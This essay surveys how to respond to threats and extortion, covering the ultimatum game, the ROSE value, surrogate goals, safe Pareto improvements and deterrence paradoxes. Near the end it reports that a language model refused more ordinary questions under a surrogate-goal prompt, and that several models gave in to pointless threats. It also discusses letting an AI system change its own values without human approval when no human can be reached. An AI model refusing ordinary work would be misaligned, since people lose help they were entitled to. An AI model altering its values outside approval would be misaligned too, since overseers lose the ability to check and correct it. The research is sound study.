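The idea of a response between full refusal and full payment comes from a fair division problem called the ultimatum game. One player proposes a way to split some money, and the other accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A proposer who knows that the responder will accept any positive amount will offer very little. A responder who rejects everything below half gives the proposer a reason to offer half, but gets nothing whenever the proposer offers less.

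Yudkowsky describes a compromise in *Planecrash*, where children divide twelve sweets. A child who thinks 6:6 is fair should accept a 7:5 split in the proposer's favor with a probability slightly below 6/7. The proposer then gets slightly less than 7 × 6/7 = 6 sweets on average, so he would do better by offering 6:6. She should accept an 8:4 split with a probability a little further below 6/8, so that greedier offers get the proposer less on average. The table applies the rule to $10, taking an equal split as fair.

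| Offer to the responder | Accept with probability just below | Proposer's average is just below | Responder's average is just below |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 5/6 (83%) | $5 | $3.33 |
| $3 | 5/7 (71%) | $5 | $2.14 |
| $2 | 5/8 (63%) | $5 | $1.25 |
| $1 | 5/9 (56%) | $5 | $0.56 |

A responder who rejected all these offers would get nothing. In the story, the children learn that a rejection isn't retaliation, because a low offer may be an honest mistake about what is fair. The rule's main advantage over flat refusal is that it allows for such mistakes. If the union and the management in Armstrong's example disagree only slightly about what is fair and both follow Yudkowsky's rule, they will usually reach a deal and avoid a strike, though neither gains by exaggerating its claim.

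Mikhail Samin extends the rule to threats and commitments, using the game of Chicken. Both drivers get −100 if they crash and 0 if they both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. Samin considers it fair to toss a coin over who swerves, which gives each driver 2 on average.

Suppose one driver commits to going straight. If the other swerves with probability *p*, the committed driver averages 5*p* − 100(1 − *p*), which is less than the coin toss's average of 2 when *p* is below about 97.1%. So the other driver swerves 97% of the time. The committed driver then averages 1.85, and the other driver averages −3.97, compared with −1 if he always swerved and −100 if he never did.

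Samin presents this as evidence that an agent can give in to most threats without encouraging them. That is true in Chicken because the committed driver risks losing 102 points to gain 3, compared with the fair outcome. Alice risks only $500 to gain $1,000, so Bob has to refuse her two times in three. Extortionists are likely to prefer threats like Alice's, which hurt the target much more than the threatener. Against these threats, the rule offers little more than refusal does.

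### What the rule requires

To calculate the limit, Bob needs to know roughly what Alice stands to gain and lose. Samin advises a target who knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs to refuse. A target with partial information should assume the threat is as attractive to her as he thinks it might be, and pay no more often than the limit for that case. If Bob thinks that pressing the button costs Alice between $100 and $500, he has to assume $100. His limit is then about 9%, and he loses nearly $9,200 on average if she threatens him anyway.

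Her payoff may also depend on what other people learn. If ruining Bob would frighten other targets into paying her an extra $600, she ends up $100 better off even if he refuses, so the threat is profitable whatever the probability that he pays.

Alice must also be able to see Bob's policy, and a probability of refusing is harder to show than a flat refusal. If Bob pays, she can't tell whether the die told him to pay or he gave in. Bob will also be tempted to ignore the die when it tells him to refuse, because once Alice has made a threat she is committed to carrying out, he is always better off paying. He needs a long record of past responses or some way to bind himself to the result of the roll.

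Samin would respond the same way to an unresponsive "stone", so that nobody gains by becoming one. A stubborn Alice can still ignore Bob's probabilities as easily as his refusals. The collision becomes less costly, but Bob's cost falls only from $10,000 to about $7,000.

Finally, the rule needs a benchmark for what the threatener should get if she makes no threat. For Alice this was the default, so Bob made sure that threatening him left her worse off than the default. If he accepted that he owed her $250, he could meet her $1,000 demand up to half the time, and she would still do no better on average than by collecting the debt. A benchmark can also include the effect of a threat. If Bob used Nash's bargaining solution with threats to decide what was fair, he would conclude that Alice should get $4,750.

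### A benchmark that gives threats no weight

The ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction, is an attempt at a benchmark for dividing gains that gives players no reason to build ways of harming each other. Its inventor wanted the division to stay the same if every player received free buttons for destroying the others' payoffs.

The simplest case has one party who can act and another who can only pay, with payoffs in money. The ROSE value then gives

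- the acting party the most she could get by acting purely for her own benefit, without being paid
- the paying party the highest total the two could reach, minus that amount

Alice can act and Bob can only pay. The table compares her original button with the version that would earn her $500.

| Pressing the button | Alice's best without payment | Highest total | Alice's ROSE value | Bob's ROSE value | Bob pays |
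|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs her $500 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Earns her $500 | $10,500 | $20,000 | $10,500 | $9,500 | $500 |

Bob pays nothing in the first case because Alice is better off not pressing the button anyway. In the second case, he pays just enough to cover what she gives up by not pressing it (in practice, perhaps a cent more). The ROSE value therefore distinguishes Schelling's threats from his warnings without requiring a judgment about Alice's intentions or her obligations to Bob. It also limits what she can charge for a warning to $500, even though Bob would be willing to pay almost $10,000 to stop her.

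If both parties can act, the calculation averages two cases, with a different party moving first in each. The first mover chooses an action, expecting the other to respond in his own interest. She keeps whatever she can gain by paying him just enough to do something better for them jointly. The second mover then proposes the best arrangement overall, guarantees her that amount and keeps the rest. Giving Bob his own costly button wouldn't change the first row of the table, because neither party would press a button for its own sake. In Chicken, if the drivers could pay each other, each would have a ROSE value of 2, the same as in the coin toss.

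One objection to the ROSE value uses the example of a baker who has already baked a loaf. He can give it to a customer or throw it away, and both are worth nothing to him, so the ROSE value lets her have it for about a cent. An honest baker could not stay in business at that price. If they had negotiated before he spent $1 on ingredients, the ROSE value would have covered his costs. If there had been only an even chance that she would want the loaf, she could have agreed in advance to pay about $2 if she did. Elhauge's example of ships that search for wrecks raises the same timing problem.

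The inventor calls the ROSE value resistant rather than immune to threats because the guarantee covers only threats made with destructive buttons of this kind. When the parties can't pay each other, a bargaining problem can also have several ROSE points, and the parties then have to bargain over which one to use. Alice and Bob could use the ROSE value as a starting point, but a stranger with a different benchmark would have no obligation to accept theirs.

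### Giving threats a harmless target

A target who refuses even occasionally will sometimes suffer the punishment. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann suggests changing what the punishment would be. The target adopts a surrogate goal, an extra goal he did not care about before, in the hope that threateners will target it instead of something he originally valued.

His example is a person who wants money but cares even more about staying alive, which makes her vulnerable to death threats. She then comes to care intensely that nobody makes a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extortionist can now demand money by threatening to make the sphere. She may well pay, since the sphere would horrify her, but if she refuses and he makes it, she is still alive.

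Most people couldn't deliberately acquire such a goal. Baumann wonders whether strong reactions to the burning of flags or holy books work similarly, with the symbol standing in for the success of a country or religion, but he calls this debatable. He thinks the method would suit advanced AI systems better, because their designers could give them the goal from the start.

A convenient surrogate goal for Bob would be to stop Alice from burning her own money. Suppose he comes to dislike her burning $500 as much as he dislikes losing his $10,000. Alice can then threaten to burn $500 instead of pressing the button. Either threat costs her $500 to carry out, and if Bob responds to both the same way, she has the same chance of being paid. If he refuses and she carries out the new threat, she loses $500 and he keeps his savings.

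The goal should rarely matter outside threats, or the target will waste resources on it, which is why Baumann picked such a specific sphere. He would prefer a goal that becomes active only when someone makes a threat, but this requires a reliable way of telling threats from trade, the problem Armstrong and Elhauge worked on. The goal should also be separate from the original ones. "Prevent murder" would be a poor choice for someone afraid of death threats, because killing her would violate both that goal and her original goal of staying alive. It also helps if the harm can grow, for example if larger spheres are worse, so that a threatener who wants to raise the stakes threatens to make a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat.

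The target may also change his mind. Once he cares about spheres, he has a reason to get rid of that goal or to protect it with another surrogate. Yudkowsky considered this instability enough to defeat the idea. Baumann replies that the target could also come to value keeping his new goals, and that an updateless agent wouldn't need to change its goals because it could adopt a policy of acting as if it cared about spheres. The surrogate goal is then a kind of commitment, and is only as reliable as the target's ability to keep commitments.

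### Private costs and hidden values

Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, identifies two further obstacles. One is that the parties may have private information. Suppose Alice has secretly found a way to press the button for $400. Burning $500 now costs her more than pressing the button, so she goes back to threatening Bob's savings.

Bob could allow for this by making the surrogate easier to threaten. If he came to care as much about the burning of $400 as about losing his savings, she would have no reason to prefer the button even at its lower cost. But if the button really costs $500, he has made extortion cheaper for her, so she would profit if he were more than 29% likely to pay, instead of 33%. Baumann sees a trade-off between deflecting more threats and keeping a strong bargaining position.

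The other obstacle is credibility. People usually infer what someone values from what he does, and a man who looks both ways before crossing the road gives plenty of evidence that he wants to live. But a good surrogate goal doesn't interfere with the rest of his life, so he never does anything that would reveal it. He could prove his sincerity by spending money to prevent spheres, but that is the waste he hoped to avoid. Baumann suggests that advanced AI systems might avoid this problem if their designers made their goals transparent.

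If Alice doesn't believe that Bob has the surrogate goal, she threatens his savings as before, and he is no worse off than if he had never adopted it. A surrogate goal may not deflect a threat when several people care about the same outcome. For example, a death threat against a woman also frightens her relatives. If each of them has adopted a different surrogate goal, an extortionist may prefer the original threat because it still pressures the whole family at once.

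### Fewer threats or less harmful ones

The next table compares Bob's policies, first without a surrogate goal and then with one. It assumes that Alice is committed and that, when Bob has a surrogate goal, she threatens to burn $500 instead of pressing the button. Bob's losses include only what he originally cared about.

| Bob's policy | Alice's average gain from a threat | Bob's average loss if she always carries it out |
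|---|---|---|
| Pays every time | +$1,000 | $1,000 |
| Pays 33% of the time | −$5 | $7,030 |
| Never pays | −$500 | $10,000 |
| Surrogate goal, pays every time | +$1,000 | $1,000 |
| Surrogate goal, pays 33% of the time | −$5 | $330 |

Only the payment probability affects how many threats Bob receives. A surrogate goal reduces the harm done when someone carries out a threat, but by itself it leaves extortion as profitable as before. Baumann accepts that the target can still lose resources and that extortionists may grow more powerful. Bob gets both benefits only in the last row, where he loses less than a habitual payer even if he deters nobody.

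The good result in that row depends on Alice choosing the harmless threat. If Bob pays equally often whichever threat she makes, she has no reason to prefer threatening to burn money. He could give her a reason by paying slightly less often when she threatens his savings. But if he never paid in either case, she would have no reason to choose the harmless threat, and if she threatened him anyway, she might as well press the button. The $330 also leaves out Bob's new concern about burned money. If he has truly changed his values, he would be as upset by the burned money as by losing everything, so the policy has helped him only if the result is judged by his earlier values.

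Baumann wants a surrogate goal to leave threats about as attractive to threateners as before. Threateners may have reason to punish a target who makes extortion less profitable, and they would aim that punishment at what he originally cared about. Baumann doesn't consider this a decisive objection to refusal, but he suggests adopting the surrogate goal first, so that any such punishment also falls on something harmless. This seems sensible for an agent that can do both, though it relies on threateners accepting the substitute even when they are angry about the refusals.

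### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) studies games that each player hands over to a representative whose strategic ability the player trusts. By default, the players would tell their representatives to play as well as they can. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask whether the players could agree on different instructions that are safe, meaning that they are guaranteed to be at least as good for everyone even though nobody knows how the representatives would have played by default.

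Bob's surrogate goal roughly fits this description. If Alice burns money whenever she would have pressed the button, Bob is better off after every refusal and she loses no more than before. Nobody has to predict how often he will refuse, or agree on how much he ought to pay. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with worst-case outcomes from advanced AI, points out that Bob doesn't need to change his values. He only has to become as likely to give in to the harmless threat as he would have been to give in to the original one, when Alice would lose the same amount by carrying out either.

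Another example is simulated conflict, in which the parties bargain as they otherwise would but agree to accept the result of a simulated war if talks fail. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* mentions single combat between champions as a possible precedent.

A party may still refuse to take part. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies players who submit computer programs that can read each other's code. A renegotiating program follows its original plan unless this leads to conflict with another renegotiating program. In that case, both programs propose outcomes that would be better for both players, and they switch if their proposals match. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player prefers to use such a program. Each also prefers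 to accept renegotiation at least to the point where she gets her lowest payoff among all efficient outcomes, meaning those that can't be improved for one player without hurting another.

In Chicken, the efficient outcomes are that one driver swerves and the other goes straight, or that they toss a coin to decide who swerves. The worst payoff for either driver in these outcomes is −1. So two drivers who have both committed to going straight could renegotiate to avoid the crash and get at least −1 each instead of −100. But neither is guaranteed the fair payoff of 2, and a driver might still end up as badly off as if he had given way.

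Oesterheld has also raised a gap in the argument for safe Pareto improvements. Showing that new instructions are better than the default doesn't show that they are better than every alternative. Bob would rather adopt a surrogate goal than go on as before, but he might do better still with a convincing policy of refusal. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to close the gap with an improvement that works whatever programs the players start with.

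### Testing surrogate goals in language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give surrogate goals to language-model agents. They know of no earlier experiments on the idea. The goal was to prevent money from being burned. An agent that adopted it correctly would give in to a threat to burn money exactly as often as it would have given in to an ordinary threat that cost the threatener the same amount.

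The researchers wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a place in its business directory. The ordinary threat is to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, and the surrogate threat is to burn as much of the company's own money as the rumours would have cost the restaurant. Each scenario also had a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, to check that the agent hadn't learned to give in to every threat. The team usually collected 20 responses to each threat and compared how often the agent gave in.

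They tested four methods.

1. A single prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
2. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, taught a model to respond to surrogate threats as it had responded to ordinary ones.
3. A three-step procedure used separate prompts to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat it replaced, and respond to the translation.
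4. A variant of this procedure used a model fine-tuned to do the translation.

The three-step procedure keeps its prompts separate because a model that has identified a threat as harmless to its user may be less likely to give in, just as Bob may be. In the last step, the prompt contains only what looks like an ordinary threat, so the harmlessness of the original can't affect the model's response.

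Fine-tuning matched the ordinary responses best, followed closely by the three-step procedure. The single prompt did much worse. For scale, an average squared error of 0.001 would mean the probability of giving in was off by about three percentage points.

The methods differed more in their side effects. In another 1,216 scenarios, the agents could stop money from burning, but nobody had made a threat. Ideally, the surrogate goal wouldn't have changed what the agents did in these scenarios.

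| Method | Approximate change in behaviour outside threats |
|---|---|
| Three-step procedure | 1–5%, depending on the model |
| Single prompt, with written reasoning | a little over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | 9% |
| Single prompt, without written reasoning | more than 10% |

The single prompt also lowered some models' scores on standard tests. Claude 3 Opus did much worse, apparently mostly because it refused more questions, while GPT-4's scores did not fall. The other methods had little or no effect on these scores. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that the three-step procedure is best overall, although GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that it gave usable results in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

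The experiments used models that are now old, and the team did its fine-tuning in April 2024. A more basic limitation is that no threatener took part, so the results show that a model can treat two kinds of threat alike, but not that a threatener would believe this and choose the harmless kind. The team also had to adjust the models' normal behaviour before the test could work. In early trials, some models never gave in, which makes a surrogate goal trivial to implement. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to bake a pizza, as readily as to real ones, which is a more urgent problem than the choice of surrogate goal.

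### Higher demands and lost opportunities

DiGiovanni's agenda, which sets out the Center on Long-Term Risk's current plans, focuses on whether AI systems will use safe Pareto improvements in time. He thinks they probably will by default, but worries that AI systems or their developers will rule out these improvements by mistake. The center plans to test current models for commitments and reasoning that would rule them out, study when each party would agree to take part, and prepare to hand some of the research to AI assistants. His informal impression is that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about the subject.

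People who expect conflict to do little damage may demand more. Suppose two states would each demand half of a disputed territory if failing to agree meant a real war. If they know that failure will only lead to a simulated war, each may demand 60% instead. A state that foresees this has a reason to reject the use of simulated war. DiGiovanni considers two conditions that might reassure it. The first is that a party makes the same demands whether or not the other takes part. The second, stricter condition is that a party makes the same demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other wouldn't take part. A state that demands 60% whether or not the other takes part, but would have demanded 50% if it had known there would be no simulation, meets only the first condition.

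Money-burning is less prone to this problem, because Alice still pays $500 when Bob refuses and so has no new reason to raise her demand. However, if Bob makes other decisions knowing that his savings are safe, he may provoke or tolerate more threats. This is one reason Oesterheld thinks an agent should adopt its surrogate goal before deciding on other commitments.

The parties may also disagree about which safe Pareto improvement to use, which brings back the bargaining problem on a smaller scale. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton) offers a partial answer. Agents that are transparent enough to each other can each secure an outcome at least as good as their least preferred trade without first agreeing on a particular improvement.

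A sensible precaution could accidentally rule out surrogate goals. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid an AI system from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult a human, and thinks it would add very little risk. Developers may still hesitate, because they would have to trust the system to judge, with nobody there to check, whether a goal is really a surrogate goal and whether consulting a human is really impossible.

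## Responding to warnings, walk-away threats and deterrent threats

Partial refusal and surrogate goals help against people who make threats because they hope for payment. But a lender who is about to repossess a car would take it even from a borrower who could never pay, so the borrower gains nothing by becoming known as someone who refuses. That reputation may even hurt him, because a lender with no hope of payment has no reason to wait.

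The second half of the two-part rule applies here. If the harm doesn't depend on anybody expecting the target to give in, refusing does nothing to prevent it, and he should treat it much as he would a flood. He compares complying, avoiding the harm in some other way, insuring against it and bargaining for better terms, then chooses whichever leaves him with the smallest loss.

### A repossession notice

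Suppose a borrower has missed three car payments of $400 and has twelve more to make, so he owes $6,000 in all. The lender writes that she will take the car unless he pays the overdue $1,200 by the end of the month. Collecting the car would cost her $500 and she could sell it at auction for $5,000, so she would rather take it than leave it with someone who doesn't pay. He would still owe her $1,500 after the sale, and a replacement car would cost him $8,000.

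| Borrower's response | Total cost to him |
|---|---|
| Catches up and finishes the loan | $6,000 |
| Pays $150 to move the missed payments to the end of the loan | $6,150 |
| Sells the car privately for $7,000, repays the loan and buys a replacement | $7,000 |
| Ignores the letter and loses the car | $9,500 |

If he has $1,200, he should catch up on his payments. If he doesn't, he should ask for more time, which costs only $150 extra. The lender has good reason to agree, since the alternative is $4,500 from the auction and a $1,500 claim against a man with no money. Ignoring the letter costs him $3,500 more than paying, and it won't make lenders less likely to repossess his next car.

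It is too late for him to buy insurance, but he could have considered it when he took out the loan. Suppose he thought then that there was a 10% chance he would lose his job, miss three payments and be unable to catch up. Insurance that covered those payments would have reduced his costs in that event from $9,500 to $4,800, so it was worth up to $470 to him on average, and more if he couldn't easily bear the loss.

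### A supplier whose costs have risen

A supplier has agreed to make 1,000 metal parts for $10 each. The price of metal then rises, and each part now costs her $13 to make, so she would lose $3,000 by delivering. Stopping would cost her only $1,000, the most compensation the buyer could realistically get from her. She tells him she will stop unless he pays $15 a part. If she stops, he will have to buy the parts elsewhere for $15 each and will lose another $2,000 through the delay. After the compensation, the order would cost him $16,000.

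| Buyer's response | What the supplier does | Cost to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Insists on $10 | Stops | $16,000 |
| Pays the $15 she demands | Delivers | $15,000 |
| Offers $12.50 and no more | Delivers, losing $500 | $12,500 |
| Accepts a cheaper alloy at the old price and spends $500 on extra finishing | Delivers, losing $500 | $10,500 |

The last row assumes that the cheaper alloy reduces her costs to $10.50 a part. Insisting on the contract is the buyer's most expensive choice, although he is within his rights to do so.

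The seller's demand contains both a warning and something closer to extortion. She would deliver for anything over $12, because she would then lose less than by stopping. She demands the other $3 of the increase only because she hopes the buyer will pay it. Elhauge's proof that both parties lose if they can't renegotiate after a true warning supports only the increase to $12. The buyer can offer $12.50 and refuse the rest, and she does better to accept that offer than to walk away.

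Paying more can still lead later suppliers to expect him to cover their losses. They then have less reason to buy metal in advance, and some may offer prices they can't afford to honour. Leaving the supplier with part of the loss reduces this problem. In his next contract, he could also link the price of the parts to the price of metal.

### Walk-away threats and outside options

An outside option is the best result a party can get by leaving a negotiation. In the earlier car sale, any price between $6,000 and $10,000 suited both parties. If the buyer can get an equally good car elsewhere for $7,500, he won't pay more than that for this one. If another customer has offered the seller $7,000, she won't take less. They can then agree only on a price between $7,000 and $7,500. If the other customer had offered her $7,800, the buyer and seller would both do better to walk away.

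Suppose she has no other customer and the buyer offers $7,400. She gains $1,400 by accepting and nothing by refusing, and however firm she is, the buyer can still buy the other car.

Giving in to a walk-away threat doesn't invite harm in the way that paying an extorter does. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann points out that a successful bargain gives other people a reason to trade with you, not to hurt you. He also observes that people who expect extortion would try to prevent it, while people who expect to bargain would try to make bargaining easier. Car dealers, for example, pay for advertisements so that more people will come and haggle with them.

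A reputation for giving way can still lower the seller's prices. Suppose she is a dealer with ten such cars and ten customers. Four customers really can buy elsewhere for $7,500. The other six would pay $8,000 but will claim to have the same alternative if it gets them a discount.

- If she never goes below $8,000, she sells six cars and gains $12,000.
- If she lets everyone pay $7,400, she sells ten and gains $14,000.
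- If she gives the discount only to customers who show her a written quote, she gains $17,600.

The dealer who believes every bluff still gains from each sale, because she can refuse any price below $6,000 and keep the car. Alice's demand is different because Bob may lose what he had if he refuses it.

### Why retaliation usually seems legitimate

The rule is harder to justify for deterrent threats. A state threatens to bomb an invader's capital because it expects the threat to influence the invader, just as Alice expects her threat to influence Bob. The invader might therefore use the argument for refusing extortion to ignore all such threats, in order to discourage them. Under the rule, the invader should instead treat the bombing as a consequence of invading, and not invade. Justifying this requires a reason to treat retaliation differently from extortion.

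Baumann's reason was that retaliation helps keep people cooperating, as with tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. With the usual payoffs, two players who both do this for ten rounds get 30 points each. A player who always defects against tit-for-tat gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. Against someone who always cooperated, the defector would get 50 points and the cooperator would get none. Retaliation thus makes cooperation the better choice, and two players who cooperate never have to retaliate.

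The law requiring people to help in an emergency works similarly. Suppose stopping to help costs a passer-by $100 of time and saves the victim from $50,000 of harm. Someone who expects to be the passer-by once and the victim once is $49,900 better off if everyone obeys the law. People who expected to be in Alice's position as often as in Bob's would have no such reason to allow extortion, because the payments would cancel out and each threat Alice carried out would destroy $10,500.

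This justifies retaliation as a practice, and only for people who might end up on either side of it. A state that is sure it will always be stronger may prefer a world without retaliation. Baumann adds that retaliation should be proportionate, and he finds retaliatory threats about as worrying as extortion. Preparing to retaliate can look the same as preparing to make threats, and willingness to retaliate can escalate a conflict.

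### When a deterrent threat works

A party that faces a deterrent threat should consider how much it values the status quo. Zagare, in *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, studies a game in which a challenger first decides whether to make a demand. If it does, the defender concedes or resists. If the defender resists, the challenger backs down or fights. Zagare calls the defender's threat credible if the defender would rather fight than concede, and capable if the challenger would rather keep the status quo than fight. The table shows the result of backward induction for three versions of the game, with each side's preferences listed from best to worst.

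| Challenger's preferences | Defender's preferences | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Defender concedes, fight, status quo, back down | Status quo, challenger backs down, fight, concede | They fight |
| Defender concedes, status quo, back down, fight | Status quo, challenger backs down, concede, fight | Status quo survives |
| Defender concedes, status quo, fight, back down | Status quo, challenger backs down, concede, fight | Defender concedes |

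In the first version, the defender would fight, but the challenger dislikes the status quo so much that it fights anyway. In the second, the defender would rather concede than fight, but the threat works because the defender knows that the challenger would back down. The third version is the same as the second except that the challenger would rather fight than back down, so deterrence fails.

Zagare criticises earlier deterrence theorists for focusing on the defender's threat and overlooking how much the challenger values the status quo. A defender may therefore deter a challenger more effectively by making peace tolerable for it than by threatening harsher punishment.

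### Carrying out the threat after deterrence fails

Once an invasion has succeeded, bombing the invader's capital would only make things worse. The defender is then in much the same position as the blackmail victim who resolved to refuse but received the letter anyway.

*Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978) raises a moral version of this problem. Kavka imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate, because spies or leaks would expose a bluff. The intention would very likely prevent the attack. But if it failed, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people, and the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Kavka also assumes that retaliation would do no more harm than the attack, or at least not much more.

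He argues that when so much harm and injustice is at stake, one should do whatever has the best expected consequences, as long as the risk of committing an inherently evil act is small at most. Three paradoxes follow.

1. It can be right to intend something that it would be wrong to do.
2. A rational and morally good person can't form this intention, because she knows she would have conclusive reasons not to act on it.
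3. It can therefore be right for her to try to corrupt herself, for example through a programme of re-education that would leave her willing to retaliate.

The first paradox contradicts the common belief that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows is wrong. Kavka replies that intentions usually matter because of the acts they lead to, whereas a deterrent intention also changes what someone else does. If it succeeds, the intended act never happens. He accepts that few real situations meet all his conditions, because bluffing is usually a promising alternative.

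The philosopher David Gauthier tried to avoid the paradox by arguing that retaliation could be rational too. In *Retaliation Rationalized*, MacIntosh (1991) describes the main step of his argument as the claim that if forming an intention serves the agent's ends, both the intention and acting on it are rational.

David Lewis replied in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984) that Gauthier was treating two actions as one. Forming the intention to retaliate may be right even though retaliating would be wrong. Lewis likewise sees no need for a single verdict on the people who stand ready to retaliate, who have protected their country in the best way available and are also prepared to commit a massacre. He doubts that the paradox has anything to do with actual American nuclear policy. It doesn't arise if retaliation would serve some further purpose, or if uncertainty about what might happen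 is enough to deter the enemy.

Gauthier later gave up much of his argument. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he compares threats with assurances. Suppose a farmer gets help with her harvest by promising to help her neighbour with his. When her turn comes, she would gain by breaking the promise, but even if she keeps it she is better off than if she had never made it. Carrying out a failed threat, however, leaves the threatener worse off than if she had made no threat, so Gauthier concludes that it is normally irrational to do so.

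Gauthier makes an exception for threats that belong to a wider policy. His example is a firm that retaliates whenever a competitor cuts prices. Suppose the policy has saved the firm $500,000 by deterring price cuts, and a price war would now cost it $100,000. Even after fighting, the firm would be $400,000 better off than without the policy, so Gauthier thinks fighting is rational. A price war that cost $2 million would fail this test, and so would what he calls an apocalyptic threat, which would bring disaster on the threatener if she carried it out.

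Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, criticizes a similar test that Gauthier had proposed for dispositions. Parfit returns to his desert island, where a man has made himself ignore all threats to escape slavery. In a momentary lapse, the woman with the bomb threatens to blow them both up unless he gives her a coconut. Suppose ignoring threats once saved the man's life, and rescuers have just landed on the beach. By Gauthier's test, he should keep the coconut and die, because his disposition has done him more good than harm overall. Parfit thinks this is absurd, since nothing the man does now can take away the benefit he has already had.

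The same objection applies to the firm. It has already saved the $500,000, and Gauthier assumes that fighting would cost the firm more than it gains, even counting the effect on its reputation. If fighting did deter enough future price cuts to be worthwhile, the firm could justify it without Gauthier's argument.

Defying a deterrent threat can still be dangerous. Kavka notes that a defender who would be unwilling to retaliate can hand the decision to people eager to punish the offence, or to a machine. The target should therefore estimate whether the defender will retaliate, even if retaliating would be irrational.

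### One side's deterrence may be the other's extortion

The main objection to the two-part rule, which readers of *Planecrash* also raised against Yudkowsky's approach, is that one party may see the other's deterrent commitment as a threat. Each party can then refuse the other's demands and carry out its own threats while believing that it is following the rule.

In an example from Gauthier, two neighbouring farmers have always shared the work of maintaining the lane to the public road. One realises that his neighbour needs the lane so much that she would maintain it alone, so he decides to stop helping. She replies that if he stops, she will stop too. Suppose the lane is worth $1,000 a year to each of them and costs $600 to maintain.

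| Who maintains the lane | She gains | He gains |
|---|---|---|
| Both | $700 | $700 |
| She alone | $400 | $1,000 |
| Nobody | $0 | $0 |

She takes the old arrangement as the default, so she thinks that he is exploiting her and that her threat is a deterrent. He thinks the default is for her to maintain the lane alone, since that is what she would do for her own benefit. On this view, she is threatening to give up $400 to extort $300 worth of work from him. If both stick to the rule, the lane falls into ruin.

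Most people would side with her, but the rule gives no reason for doing so. Zagare's terms don't help either, because he defines a defender as a party that prefers the status quo to every other outcome, which describes a contented slave owner as well as a peaceful state. The parties can't always fall back on an equal split either. If a silk merchant gives half of his remaining silk to each highwayman who could otherwise burn it all, he has only a sixteenth left after meeting four of them.

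The farmers could have avoided the dispute by agreeing on the default in writing before either had a grievance. Without an agreement, the threatened farmer can still compare the costs. Helping would cost him $300 and a ruined lane would cost him $1,000, so he should help if he thinks the chance of her carrying out her threat is more than 30%. But a victim of extortion could make the same calculation, so it doesn't show which farmer is right.

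### Two mistakes about what kind of threat it is

Even if the parties agree on the default, a target can misjudge what the other party would do. One mistake is to refuse a true warning. Suppose a woman has resolved never to give in to threats, so she throws away her mortgage lender's letters about $5,000 of missed payments. The lender forces a sale. She loses her home and $40,000 through the low price and legal costs, and her refusal deters nobody.

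The opposite mistake is to accept extortion presented as a warning. Armstrong's negotiator, for example, said that he might not be able to control his army. If the other side gives up a province to help him keep the soldiers calm, he learns that he can gain territory by having an unruly army. The first mistake usually does the target a lot of harm at once, while much of the harm from the second comes later, through further demands.

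The bandits who demand half of a village's wheat show how hard it can be to avoid both mistakes. Suppose the village has 100 sacks and the bandits demand 50. If a murderous band attacked, it would take all 100 sacks but suffer injuries worth 60 to it. It would rather have the 50, but it would still gain 40 by attacking, so its demand is a true warning. A weaker band would suffer injuries worth 110 sacks and lose 10 by attacking, so the same demand from it is a bluff.

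If the farmers value their wheat and their lives together at 1,100 sacks, they should pay a band of unknown type when there is more than a one-in-22 chance that it is murderous. But more weak bands will come if the farmers are known to pay, although a reputation for refusing won't stop the murderous ones from attacking.

### Evidence about what the speaker would do

A target can often find out whether the speaker would benefit from carrying out the threat. The borrower can look up auction prices for his car, and the buyer of the metal parts can check the price of metal. The target can also look at the size of the demand. A supplier giving a true warning needs enough to cover her losses, so a demand based on what the buyer can afford is suspicious.

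Another test is to offer a remedy that prevents the harm without giving the speaker what she asked for. The buyer could offer to supply the metal himself. If the supplier's costs really are the problem, this should suit her about as well as a higher price. The other side could offer to help the negotiator arrest his mutinous officers, or ask to send observers to their camp. If he will accept nothing but the province, he probably has more control over the army than he admits. If a highwayman warns a merchant about robbers further along the road and offers to protect him for a share of the silk, the merchant can ask other travellers whether the robbers exist and what another guard would cost.

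Displays of determination are harder to interpret. Someone giving a true warning has no need to look committed, so an angry speech or a machine wired to go off at noon is some evidence of extortion, although sincere people also get angry. Past behaviour can mislead too, because an extorter may punish one refusal to frighten other targets. Learning that a band of raiders has attacked villages without making any demand is more informative. Baumann advises considering how strong a signal is, since both sides want to appear committed whatever they intend.

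### Deciding when the evidence is unclear

A target who remains uncertain can still use his critical risk, as long as he counts the further demands that a payment might attract as part of what he would lose by complying.

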